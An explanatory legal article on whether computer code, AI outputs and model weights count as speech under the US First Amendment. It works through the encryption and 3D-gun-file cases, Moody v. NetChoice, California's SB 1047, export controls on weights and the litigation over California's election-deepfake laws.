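# First Amendment challenges to AI regulation in the United States: code, outputs and model weights as speech

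## Free-speech tests and the early cases on computer code

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds Congress, states and cities, and both people and companies can claim its protection. In the 1990s, programmers began invoking it against laws that restricted the code they could share. Opponents of AI laws now make similar arguments, claiming that computer code, the outputs of AI systems (the text, images, audio or video they produce on request) and even a model's weights are speech. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model turns an input into an output.

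If a law restricts speech, the government has to justify it in court, often under a test that few laws pass, whereas a law that restricts only conduct needs little more than a plausible reason.

A federal case starts in a district court. The loser can appeal to a regional court of appeals, called a circuit, and the Supreme Court reviews a small number of circuit decisions. A circuit's ruling binds only the district courts in its region, so circuits can disagree for decades, as they have about code.

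### The questions a court asks

A court first asks whether the law affects speech at all. Most of what people do is conduct, and doing it to make a point does not turn it into speech, though the line between the two is not always clear. David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court assumed that the act was expressive enough for the First Amendment to apply, but upheld his conviction. Lawyers call these two steps coverage and protection. Speech is covered if the First Amendment applies, which requires the government to justify the law, and it is protected if that justification fails and the speaker wins. The slogan "code is speech" conflates the two, which causes much of the confusion in this field.

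If the law does affect speech, the court asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on political signs is content-based, while a ban on all signs above a certain size is not. Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. Under this test, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that ignores content, or that regulates conduct and burdens speech only as a side effect, faces intermediate scrutiny, which many laws pass. The law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden no more speech than that interest requires. The choice of test therefore often decides the case, and the parties spend much of their effort arguing over it.

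Judges are especially wary of prior restraint, a rule that stops speech, or requires permission for it, before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve every film before a cinema could show it. The Court set conditions for any licensing of speech: the censor must decide within a short fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this kind of licensing an administrative prior restraint. They contrast it with the classic kind, a flat ban on publishing, which the government can defend only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

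Compelled speech is speech that the government orders someone to make. New Hampshire required drivers to display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their license plates, and in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) the Supreme Court held that the state could not punish a man for covering it. Courts more readily uphold orders to print plain facts on commercial products.

A court also needs to know how broadly the challenger is attacking the law. An as-applied challenge is a claim that the law is invalid in the challenger's own case, while a facial challenge is a claim that it is invalid in general. A successful facial challenge removes the law for everyone. Challengers often ask early on for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the case proceeds, and they must show that they are likely to win to get one.

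### Bernstein and the export license

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, two C programs and, later, a set of English instructions. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish. The Department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to "export" any of it, although it later conceded that the paper needed no license. When the Commerce Department took over the rules in 1996, it defined export to include posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach. Exporters needed a license for encryption code on a floppy disk but not for the same code in a printed book.

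Bernstein sued and won in the district court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, agreed with him, two to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, treated the rules as a prior restraint. *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a Supreme Court case on newspaper racks, held that a speaker may challenge a licensing rule on its face, without applying for the license, if officials have wide discretion and the rule has a close enough connection to expression. Officials had wide discretion here because they could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", with no more specific standard to guide them.

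The connection to expression was a harder question, and it required Fletcher to decide what code is. Source code is a program as people write and read it, and object code is the same program translated into the digits that a machine runs. Fletcher relied on the fact that people read source code, and on the evidence. Cryptographers had stated in many filings that they used source code to set out ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations, and the government offered nothing to rebut this evidence. Snuffle itself was a good example of code used to express ideas. Bernstein had left out the hash function, which the program needed to encrypt anything. He did so partly as a political joke, since the rules controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, and he had shown that anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption program.

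The government replied that it was concerned only with what the code did, since source code can control a computer without telling its user anything. Fletcher answered that source code does not control a computer directly, because someone must translate it before it can run. She also reasoned that if any function at all were enough to cancel constitutional protection, spoken words would lose theirs once computers could obey voice commands. She added in a footnote that the Supreme Court had not begun its analysis of O'Brien's draft-card burning by asking whether the fire had a practical use, such as keeping him warm.

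After finding that expression was at stake, she concluded that the rules failed the *Freedman* conditions. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

Fletcher kept the holding narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she took no position on object code because the case did not involve any. Mark and Scher wrongly report that the court found object code unprotected. Judge Nelson, dissenting, accepted that professors sometimes use source code to express ideas, but thought that most people who export it want to send a working tool. He therefore thought Bernstein should have challenged the rules only as they applied to him, not on their face.

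Fletcher's opinion is not binding precedent anywhere, even for trial judges in California, because the court withdrew it. In September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the government changed its rules in January 2000 so that people could export publicly available encryption source code without a license, and the court later dropped the rehearing as moot. Judges elsewhere can borrow the opinion's reasoning, and they have. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning supports only the modest proposition that being code does not stop something from being speech.

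### Junger, Corley and the padlock

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law. The trial judge ruled against him on the ground that such code is "inherently functional". In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed and went further than Fletcher had. She had asked how cryptographers used their code, but the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers can exchange ideas through it. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. A court would consider what the code does only when it applied intermediate scrutiny. The government had amended its rules in the meantime, and the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid.

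*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that First Amendment coverage may provide little protection. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, in both source and object code. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids trafficking in such tools, and obtained an injunction. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, classified code by its audience. As Judge Krause (2026) describes this scheme in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, instructions from a programmer to a computer are never speech, messages to a program's user sometimes are, and code that one programmer sends to another is covered, including object code.

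So Corley had a First Amendment claim, but he lost it under intermediate scrutiny and the injunction stood, because Congress had targeted the program's capacity to decrypt a disc rather than the information it conveyed to readers. The court had drawn part of this approach from a case it had decided the year before, *CFTC v. Vartuli*, about software that issued signals to buy and sell currency futures, which customers were meant to obey without thinking. The court did not count those signals as speech, although they were words on a screen for a person to read.

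Orin Kerr, a law professor, criticized *Junger* in *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000). He imagined someone who has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. The best way is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, so by the reasoning in *Junger* the padlock is speech. Every other object and act is also an excellent means of conveying information about itself. Robbing a bank, for example, is a good way to teach bank robbery. The test in *Junger* therefore cannot separate speech from conduct, because everything passes it.

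The objection is strong against *Junger*, which required only that code could be used expressively. It is weaker against Fletcher's opinion, which relied on evidence that a particular group of people did write and read source code to discuss ideas. There was no similar evidence about padlocks. A defender of *Junger* can also reply that Kerr's worry belongs at a later stage of the analysis. Code that counts as speech can still be regulated, as it was in Corley's case, and a court can weigh the danger of what the code does when it applies the First Amendment test.

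### Files for 3D-printed guns

In the litigation over printable guns, the central issue became the stage of the First Amendment analysis at which courts should consider what code does. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making firearms on a 3D printer, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Its first dispute was with the State Department, again over export rules. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused the company a preliminary injunction because of the risk to national security, and left the speech question undecided.

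New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company in July 2018 to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in the state except licensed manufacturers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. Texas and New Jersey courts then disagreed over procedure for years. On February 12, 2026, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled against the company.

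Krause, who wrote the opinion, held that code can be speech but cannot be presumed to be. Anyone claiming First Amendment protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. The Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent. She adopted Kerr's argument and rejected the comparison to a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use and cannot make anything happen by itself. The company had also argued that its files were "information" and therefore speech. In response, Krause cited cases on aeronautical charts, which are full of information but which courts treat as products, more like a compass than a book.

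To decide whether the First Amendment covers code, a judge in the Third Circuit must now consider its technical nature (source or object code, for instance), how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a comment in a Richmond law journal, calls this a new five-factor test. That may overstate it, because Krause did not rank the factors, and the complaint contained too few facts for her to apply them to a gun file. It listed file formats without explaining which ones a printer could use or what they conveyed, and it claimed in general terms that every file had technical, artistic and political value. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add facts. The panel upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the files are speech.

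Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) presented the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection. That is true in the Third Circuit, which had never decided the question, but the ruling protects publishers of code less than *Junger* does. Under *Junger*, a publisher of source code has a First Amendment claim from the start, and the state must justify its law. Under Krause's approach, the state does not have to justify its law until the publisher pleads facts about how people use the code.

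The company's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement between the circuits. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that courts should consider what code does only after deciding whether the First Amendment covers it, as in *Junger*, and that the company's files would have qualified under that rule because they do not run by themselves. The circuits do disagree, but it is less certain that this complaint would have survived under *Junger*. That case was about source code, which programmers read, and Krause observed that design files may not fit the division into source and object code. According to the Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response and the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of December 2, the justices had not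 said whether they would take the case.

### Moody v. NetChoice

The Supreme Court has never decided when code is speech. It came closest in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned how social media companies use code. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove, demote or label their users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged both laws on their face.

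Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, as a newspaper editor does when choosing what to print. This is true even if the platform lets nearly everything through or uses algorithms to carry out its rules. A state may not override those choices to give the public what it considers a better balance of views. Kagan expressly set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online and apply no standards of the company's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the opinion but wrote in a concurrence that she doubted a human would be making an expressive choice if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the tool to determine what was hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, dismissed the majority's discussion of the platforms'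 rights as nonbinding.

All nine justices agreed to send both cases back because neither court of appeals had done the analysis that a facial challenge requires. The lower courts had focused on Facebook's news feed and YouTube's home page. The laws might also reach direct messages, email filters, payment services and customer reviews, which nobody had examined. A court must now determine everything that a law covers and decide which applications violate the First Amendment. The challenger wins only if those applications are substantial in relation to the legitimate ones.

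That puts a heavy burden on anyone who wants a broad technology law struck down entirely, because the challenger has to account for uses that may have little to do with their own business. An as-applied challenge is easier to prove but leaves the law in force for everyone else. *Moody* did not involve a licensing scheme, and the *Lakewood* rule that let Bernstein challenge the export regulations without first applying for a license is still in place.

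## SB 1047 and the argument over model weights and outputs

In 2024, a California bill brought the argument about code to AI models. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Opponents said the bill censored both the models' weights and their outputs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so no court ruled on it, but by then lawyers had worked out many of the positions in the dispute.

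### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions for material such as trade secrets. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

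Under SB 1047, critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The attorney general could sue, and the penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

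SB 1047's duty of reasonable care extended to copies of a model, including many that other people had modified. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, run it and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. So although the bill did not explicitly ban open release, a developer could not have openly released a model that was safe enough only with those controls.

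Wiener softened the bill on August 15, 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter of the bill, lists the changes. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, rather than provide "reasonable assurance". They no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing state agency. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning another developer's model had no obligations under the bill. One amendment slightly worsened the free-speech problem by adding a form of compelled speech. It required developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports that they would previously have sent only to the state. The amendments kept the ban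 on releasing dangerous models.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message does not mention free speech.

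### Two claims of censorship

*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called an early version of the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech – in this case, code" and predicted a lawsuit. The label fits the final version poorly, because developers would not have needed an official's permission to release a model. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the state could have sued them if they judged it badly. The attorney general could also have asked a court to forbid a release, and such an order would have come much closer to a prior restraint.

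The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, made the claim about outputs in comments to a federal inquiry into open models. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, argued that strict scrutiny should apply if a government makes developers train models to "respond in certain government-preferred ways to user prompts". They also defended weights as speech by comparing them to object code. The trial judge in Bernstein's encryption case had written that object code is like the roll of a player piano, which directs an instrument and is still music. The appeals panel took no position on object code, so the comparison has little authority behind it.

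Free speech was only one of the constitutional complaints about the bill. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) led with the argument that SB 1047 interfered with interstate commerce.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, had already rejected the claim about weights in April 2024. He printed the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from the list of numbers without running the model or analyzing it by computer. He argued that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas they use weights to make a machine produce outputs. He considered the objection that weights are scientific data, which may be protected even when nobody can read them, as with the raw trace of a seismograph. He answered that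 people mainly use weights to run a model and seldom to describe the world.

Rozenshtein allowed two exceptions. If someone published weights to protest regulation, intermediate scrutiny would apply. A limit on weights might also violate users' rights by stopping them from using a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would. He thought the second problem was small because most people use models through a company's servers and never need the weights. That is a weak answer to people who do need them. Chilson and Whitehair's institute builds tools on an open model from the French company Mistral, partly to save money and partly to avoid depending on a company whose policy positions the institute may oppose. A court would have to consider the institute's claim even if most users had no similar one.

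In June, Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, applied the argument to SB 1047 in a Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They pointed out that nobody writes weights, since an automated process produces them, and that leading experts had needed months to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Weights therefore fail, they argued, the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone intend a particular message and that an audience be likely to understand it. The Court has since loosened that test. In *Hurley* (1995), a parade case, it observed that abstract paintings and nonsense verse would fail if every speaker needed a clear message.

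The three scholars also argued, without relying on this test, that SB 1047 restricted weights because of what a model can do, regardless of what the weights might express. Courts have upheld limits on source code for the same reason, as in Corley's case about the DVD program, even though source code is far more expressive than weights. The scholars compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though protesters cannot burn effigies while it lasts. This argument is safer for the state because it holds even if a judge decides that weights are partly expressive.

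Paradis (2024) replied in July, shortly after *Moody v. NetChoice*, in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He distinguished a model's algorithms, which are instructions that courts give governments room to regulate, from its weights. The weights of a language model are data that encode a huge collection of human speech, and people choose what goes into it. He wrote that a model trained on Fox News transcripts would differ starkly from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He argued that if *Moody* protects a company that curates other people's posts, it should also protect a company that curates training data. He did not think it mattered that people can't read the weights, because nearly all electronic speech, including the pits on a compact disc, is unreadable until a machine decodes it.

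The point about decoding defeats any rule that speech must be legible in its raw form. But it supports protecting weights less strongly than Paradis suggests, because a disc plays back the song that someone recorded on it, whereas a model produces text that nobody put there. Paradis conceded that models do not preserve a faithful copy, but replied that the difference does not matter under existing doctrine. The point about curation is more persuasive, but SB 1047 did not dictate which texts developers trained on.

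Paradis also claims too much when he concludes that strict scrutiny should apply to laws that target a model's size. Even if weights are pure speech, a content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny. He would need to show that a law targeting size depends on the model's content, and a threshold of computing operations does not obviously do so.

Most later work disagrees with him. Mark and Scher, who favor restrictions on dangerous models, draw the same distinction but reach nearly the opposite result: the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and probably does not protect weights. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, grant that weights look at first like a compressed copy of expressive material, and that a photograph or a song keeps its protection when its format changes. They argue that weights differ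 because no one means them to produce any particular text, whereas someone intended the photograph and the song, just as a composer meant a piano roll to play a certain tune. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also call weights functional and treat releasing them as conduct.

The Third Circuit's February 2026 ruling on gun files also makes the developer's position harder, at least in that region, because a developer there would have to plead facts about how people use weights to communicate. Researchers exchange and study weights, and a developer could file statements from them, as Bernstein did from cryptographers. The state would answer with Kerr's padlock argument, that an object does not become speech because experts learn from taking it apart. A researcher who publishes a small model's weights so that colleagues can check a paper's claims would have a better case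 than a company releasing a commercial product.

### Export controls on weights

The federal government has come closer than California to restricting weights. In early 2024, a coalition led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla responded to reports that the Commerce Department was considering export controls on some AI systems, warning that controls on publishing weights could raise First Amendment problems. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring for risks. House Science Committee Democrats cited that advice in a letter to Wiener criticizing SB 1047.

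In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule on advanced chips that also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights, so it did not apply to the people who could most easily have repeated Bernstein's argument. The department withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

If a future regulation applied to open weights, a developer could reuse much of Bernstein's argument. The regulation would again require a license and would probably give officials wide discretion over national security. But the *Lakewood* rule requires a close enough connection to expression, so the parties would have to argue at the start of the case over whether anyone communicates through weights.

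### Whose speech an output is

Outputs are easier to defend as speech than weights, because people can read outputs. But it is difficult to identify whose rights a law on outputs would violate. It could be the developer who trained the model, the user who asks it for something, or the listener who receives the result.

The argument for developers is that building a model involves editorial choices. The free-speech group FIRE objects on this ground to laws that push developers to suppress lawful outputs or restrict what their models can do. But Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody communicates when a system like ChatGPT produces text. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein note that ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it. Developers also disown what their models produce.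 Atkinson and colleagues quote Google's notice that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views, and observe that a company claiming outputs as its own speech might have to accept liability for them.

These objections are strongest against the claim that every output is the developer's speech. But a company that writes a policy on how its model should discuss abortion, and trains the model to follow it, has made a choice much like an editor's. Atkinson and colleagues accept that protection becomes more likely as a developer directs a model toward particular outputs. The one relevant early ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went against the developer.

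The user has a simpler claim. Mark and Scher treat the model as a tool that amplifies a person's speech, as money does in a political campaign, and they think the user keeps protection even though the tool is unpredictable. Atkinson and colleagues reply that a prompt does not determine the text that comes back, so the link between the user's intention and the output is weak. A 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposes a test, borrowed from the US Copyright Office, based on how much a person contributed to the output and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tighten an article would pass this test, but a campaign operative who gives a swarm of AI agents a general goal and never sees the messages they post would not.

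That test may exclude too much if a court applies it to everything a user publishes. Someone who reads a paragraph from a chatbot, agrees with it and posts it under their own name is speaking, however little they contributed to the wording, just as people do with greeting cards. But a law that keeps a model off the market removes one tool without forbidding anyone to publish anything, and Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that tools for expression get weaker protection than expression itself.

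An argument based on listeners' rights does not require identifying a speaker. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued for protecting AI outputs in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), which Atkinson and colleagues criticize for assuming that outputs are speech. According to Mark and Scher, Volokh later argued that the Supreme Court has protected even the speech of foreign propagandists and the dead because of its value to the audience. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for instance, the Court held that Americans could receive communist propaganda from abroad without first having to ask the post office for it. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* applies the same argument to chatbots, claiming that their outputs are information the public has a right to receive. It introduces Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), which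 makes the broader claim that most current proposals to regulate AI, such as bans on AI companions for minors, are content-based and fail strict scrutiny.

Critics answer that the propagandists in *Lamont* were people. Atkinson and colleagues write that a person may find deep meaning in a rock, but the city can still remove it. The Knight essay cites a court that refused to recognize a right to hear captive monkeys. It adds that under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), listeners must show an interest in specific speech before they can sue. A regular user of a particular model could probably meet that requirement.

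A law forbidding chatbots to criticize the government would be a hard case for the critics. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts would rightly strike it down. If neither the developer nor the user composed the criticism, the right most obviously belongs to the reader. The three scholars accept that listeners have some rights but would protect them with a less demanding test. Atkinson and colleagues hold that users have little or no right to receive outputs, so the example is much harder for them to explain.

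### A ban on releasing a dangerous model

Suppose a state forbids the release of any model that fails a mass-casualty test. Experts red-team the model, trying every prompt they can think of to make it design a new biological weapon, and it fails if it produces a workable design. A developer whose model has failed sues, together with people who want to use the model.

| If the court accepts that... | it would apply... | and the likely winner is... |
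|---|---|---|
| weights are not speech | no First Amendment test | the state |
| weights are partly expressive, like source code | intermediate scrutiny | the state, if it can prove the danger |
| weights are a curated body of speech | strict scrutiny, according to Paradis | uncertain |
| outputs are the developer's speech | strict scrutiny, if the test is content-based | uncertain, though few developers would claim a weapon design as their message |
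| users have a right to the model as a tool | intermediate scrutiny, if the law targets a capability | the state, if safer versions can still go on sale |
| listeners have a right to receive outputs | strict scrutiny, if the test is content-based | the state as to weapon designs; uncertain as to the lawful outputs lost with them |

Much depends on whether the safety test is content-based. The state would say that it regulates a capability, as Congress did with Corley's program. That argument is convincing for a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself, but less so for one that produces weapon designs, which do harm only after a person reads and follows them. Examiners also have to read the output to decide whether the model has failed, and Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would call such a test content-based.

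*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) supports them. The case concerned a federal ban on aiding foreign terrorist groups, which also prevented an American organization from teaching two such groups how to use international law. The Supreme Court refused to apply intermediate scrutiny, because the forbidden aid consisted of speech. It then upheld the ban anyway, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a government can have a compelling interest in preventing a somewhat speculative future harm. But the ban applied only to people who worked with the groups, which a developer who posts weights publicly does not do, and the Court stressed that everyone could still speak independently.

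Under strict scrutiny, the challengers would also propose less restrictive means, such as letting the developer offer the model from its own servers behind filters. The state could allow that and still forbid open release, since users can remove the safeguards from published weights. An exception for information that is already public, like the one in SB 1047, would help the state show that it restricted no more than necessary. If the law covered only the largest models, the challengers could cite Newsom's veto message, which said that smaller models may be just as dangerous. Courts applying strict scrutiny count it against a law if it leaves much of the danger unaddressed.

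Even under intermediate scrutiny, the state would need evidence that the harm is real and that the ban would reduce it. A failed test is better evidence than a prediction, and the evidence would be stronger still if the experts showed that the model helped people substantially more than a library or a search engine does.

The state could instead require a permit before every release. Mark and Scher think a permit scheme could survive if it set clear standards and met the *Freedman* conditions. A court order against a single release would be harder to defend. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a trial judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A case over weights could end the same way if someone posted them online before the judge ruled.

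## The suits against California's election-deepfake laws

Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two California laws against election deepfakes. A deepfake is realistic audio or video, made or altered digitally, of a person saying or doing something they did not. Challengers sued over both laws, and the same trial judge held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with a federal statute on internet platforms.

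### The Harris parody and the two laws

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", published a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris on X and YouTube. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", and the title included the word "PARODY". Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video that day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal". He signed the two election-deepfake laws on September 17. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a timeline by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the nonprofit that represents him.

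AB 2839 forbade anyone to distribute, knowingly and with malice, election communications containing "materially deceptive content", meaning digitally made or altered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It covered fake depictions of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and fake depictions of officials, ballots or voting machines that were reasonably likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban applied for 120 days before any California election and, except for depictions of candidates, for 60 days afterward. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages or for a court order against it. Satirists had to label their media as manipulated. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text in the video.

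AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), from the company that runs X, describes their duties. A platform had to let Californians report deceptive election content and answer each report within 36 hours. It had 72 hours to remove content posted in the 120 days before an election, or to label content posted earlier, up to six months before the election. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could sue a platform that kept a video up, but the law gave nobody a claim against a platform that wrongly took one down. A platform in doubt therefore had good reason to remove the video. The law exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, but did not define either term.

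### The injunction of October 2024

AB 2839 took effect immediately, so Kohls asked the court to block it first. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed on October 2 in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

California argued that the law punished only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, a defense that did not depend on whether AI-made video is speech. The state relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals but distinguished lies, such as impersonating a government officer, that cause a legally recognized harm. California argued that damage to an election was a harm of this kind.

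Mendez answered that the harms in *Alvarez* came from established legal claims, which did not include damage to "electoral integrity." AB 2839 also required only a reasonable likelihood of harm, not actual harm. He suggested that an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout might break the law if someone thought it undermined confidence in the election result.

His reasoning was weaker when he cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the idea that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. That is true of attacks on the government as an institution, but the same decision lets an individual official win damages for a defamatory statement that the speaker knew was false. A fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe could meet that standard.

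Because AB 2839 singled out election content and regulated it based on whether it was true, Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that California has a compelling interest in fair elections, but he called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and thought the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. Other people can respond to a false video, its victims can sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, and a less intrusive labeling requirement might be valid.

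The injunction left in force only a rule requiring audio-only recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between. Neither side had raised this rule, and Mendez thought it reasonable on its face. California did not appeal the injunction.

### The judgment of August 2025

The Babylon Bee, a satire website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who posts political humor, joined the case. Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling that a judge can make without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. On August 29, 2025, Mendez ruled for the challengers in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*.

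He again found the law content-based, and this time also found that it discriminated by viewpoint and speaker. Deepfakes that hurt a candidate could break the law, but flattering ones could not. Candidates could post labeled deepfakes of themselves, and broadcasters could air deepfakes with a disclaimer, while most other people could not post them at all.

The viewpoint finding is debatable. Defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods, and few people think it discriminates by viewpoint. Strict scrutiny did not depend on the finding, because California agreed that it applies to content-based laws on political expression. But the finding mattered to the facial challenge. California argued that *Moody* required the court to weigh the law's valid applications, such as those to defamatory deepfakes, against the invalid ones. Mendez replied that a law that discriminates on its face does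 so every time it applies, so its valid applications could not save it. He added only briefly that the invalid applications would outweigh the valid ones anyway. An appeals court that rejected his reasoning on viewpoint discrimination would have to weigh them much more carefully.

California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has long allowed. Mendez found too many differences. Defamation law protects reputations and lets only the people harmed sue, while AB 2839 also protected "electoral prospects" and let any recipient sue, even over a repost. Fraud requires that someone relied on a lie and suffered an injury, and AB 2839 required neither. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly".

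California was more successful in showing that deepfakes are dangerous. The legislature had cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and urged people not to vote. The state's expert, the political scientist R. Michael Alvarez (not the Alvarez of the 2012 case), presented research on how deepfakes can change voters' choices, keep them from voting and reduce their trust in results. Mendez accepted this evidence and found that political deepfakes put elections at risk and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them.

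The law failed because Mendez thought narrower laws could serve that interest. He suggested that California could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also restrict its law to falsehoods that actually coerce or intimidate voters or interfere with voting, let only the candidates harmed by unprotected falsehoods sue, or pay for public education about AI. Even a ban limited to interfering with voters might well cover the New Hampshire robocalls, which were California's best example.

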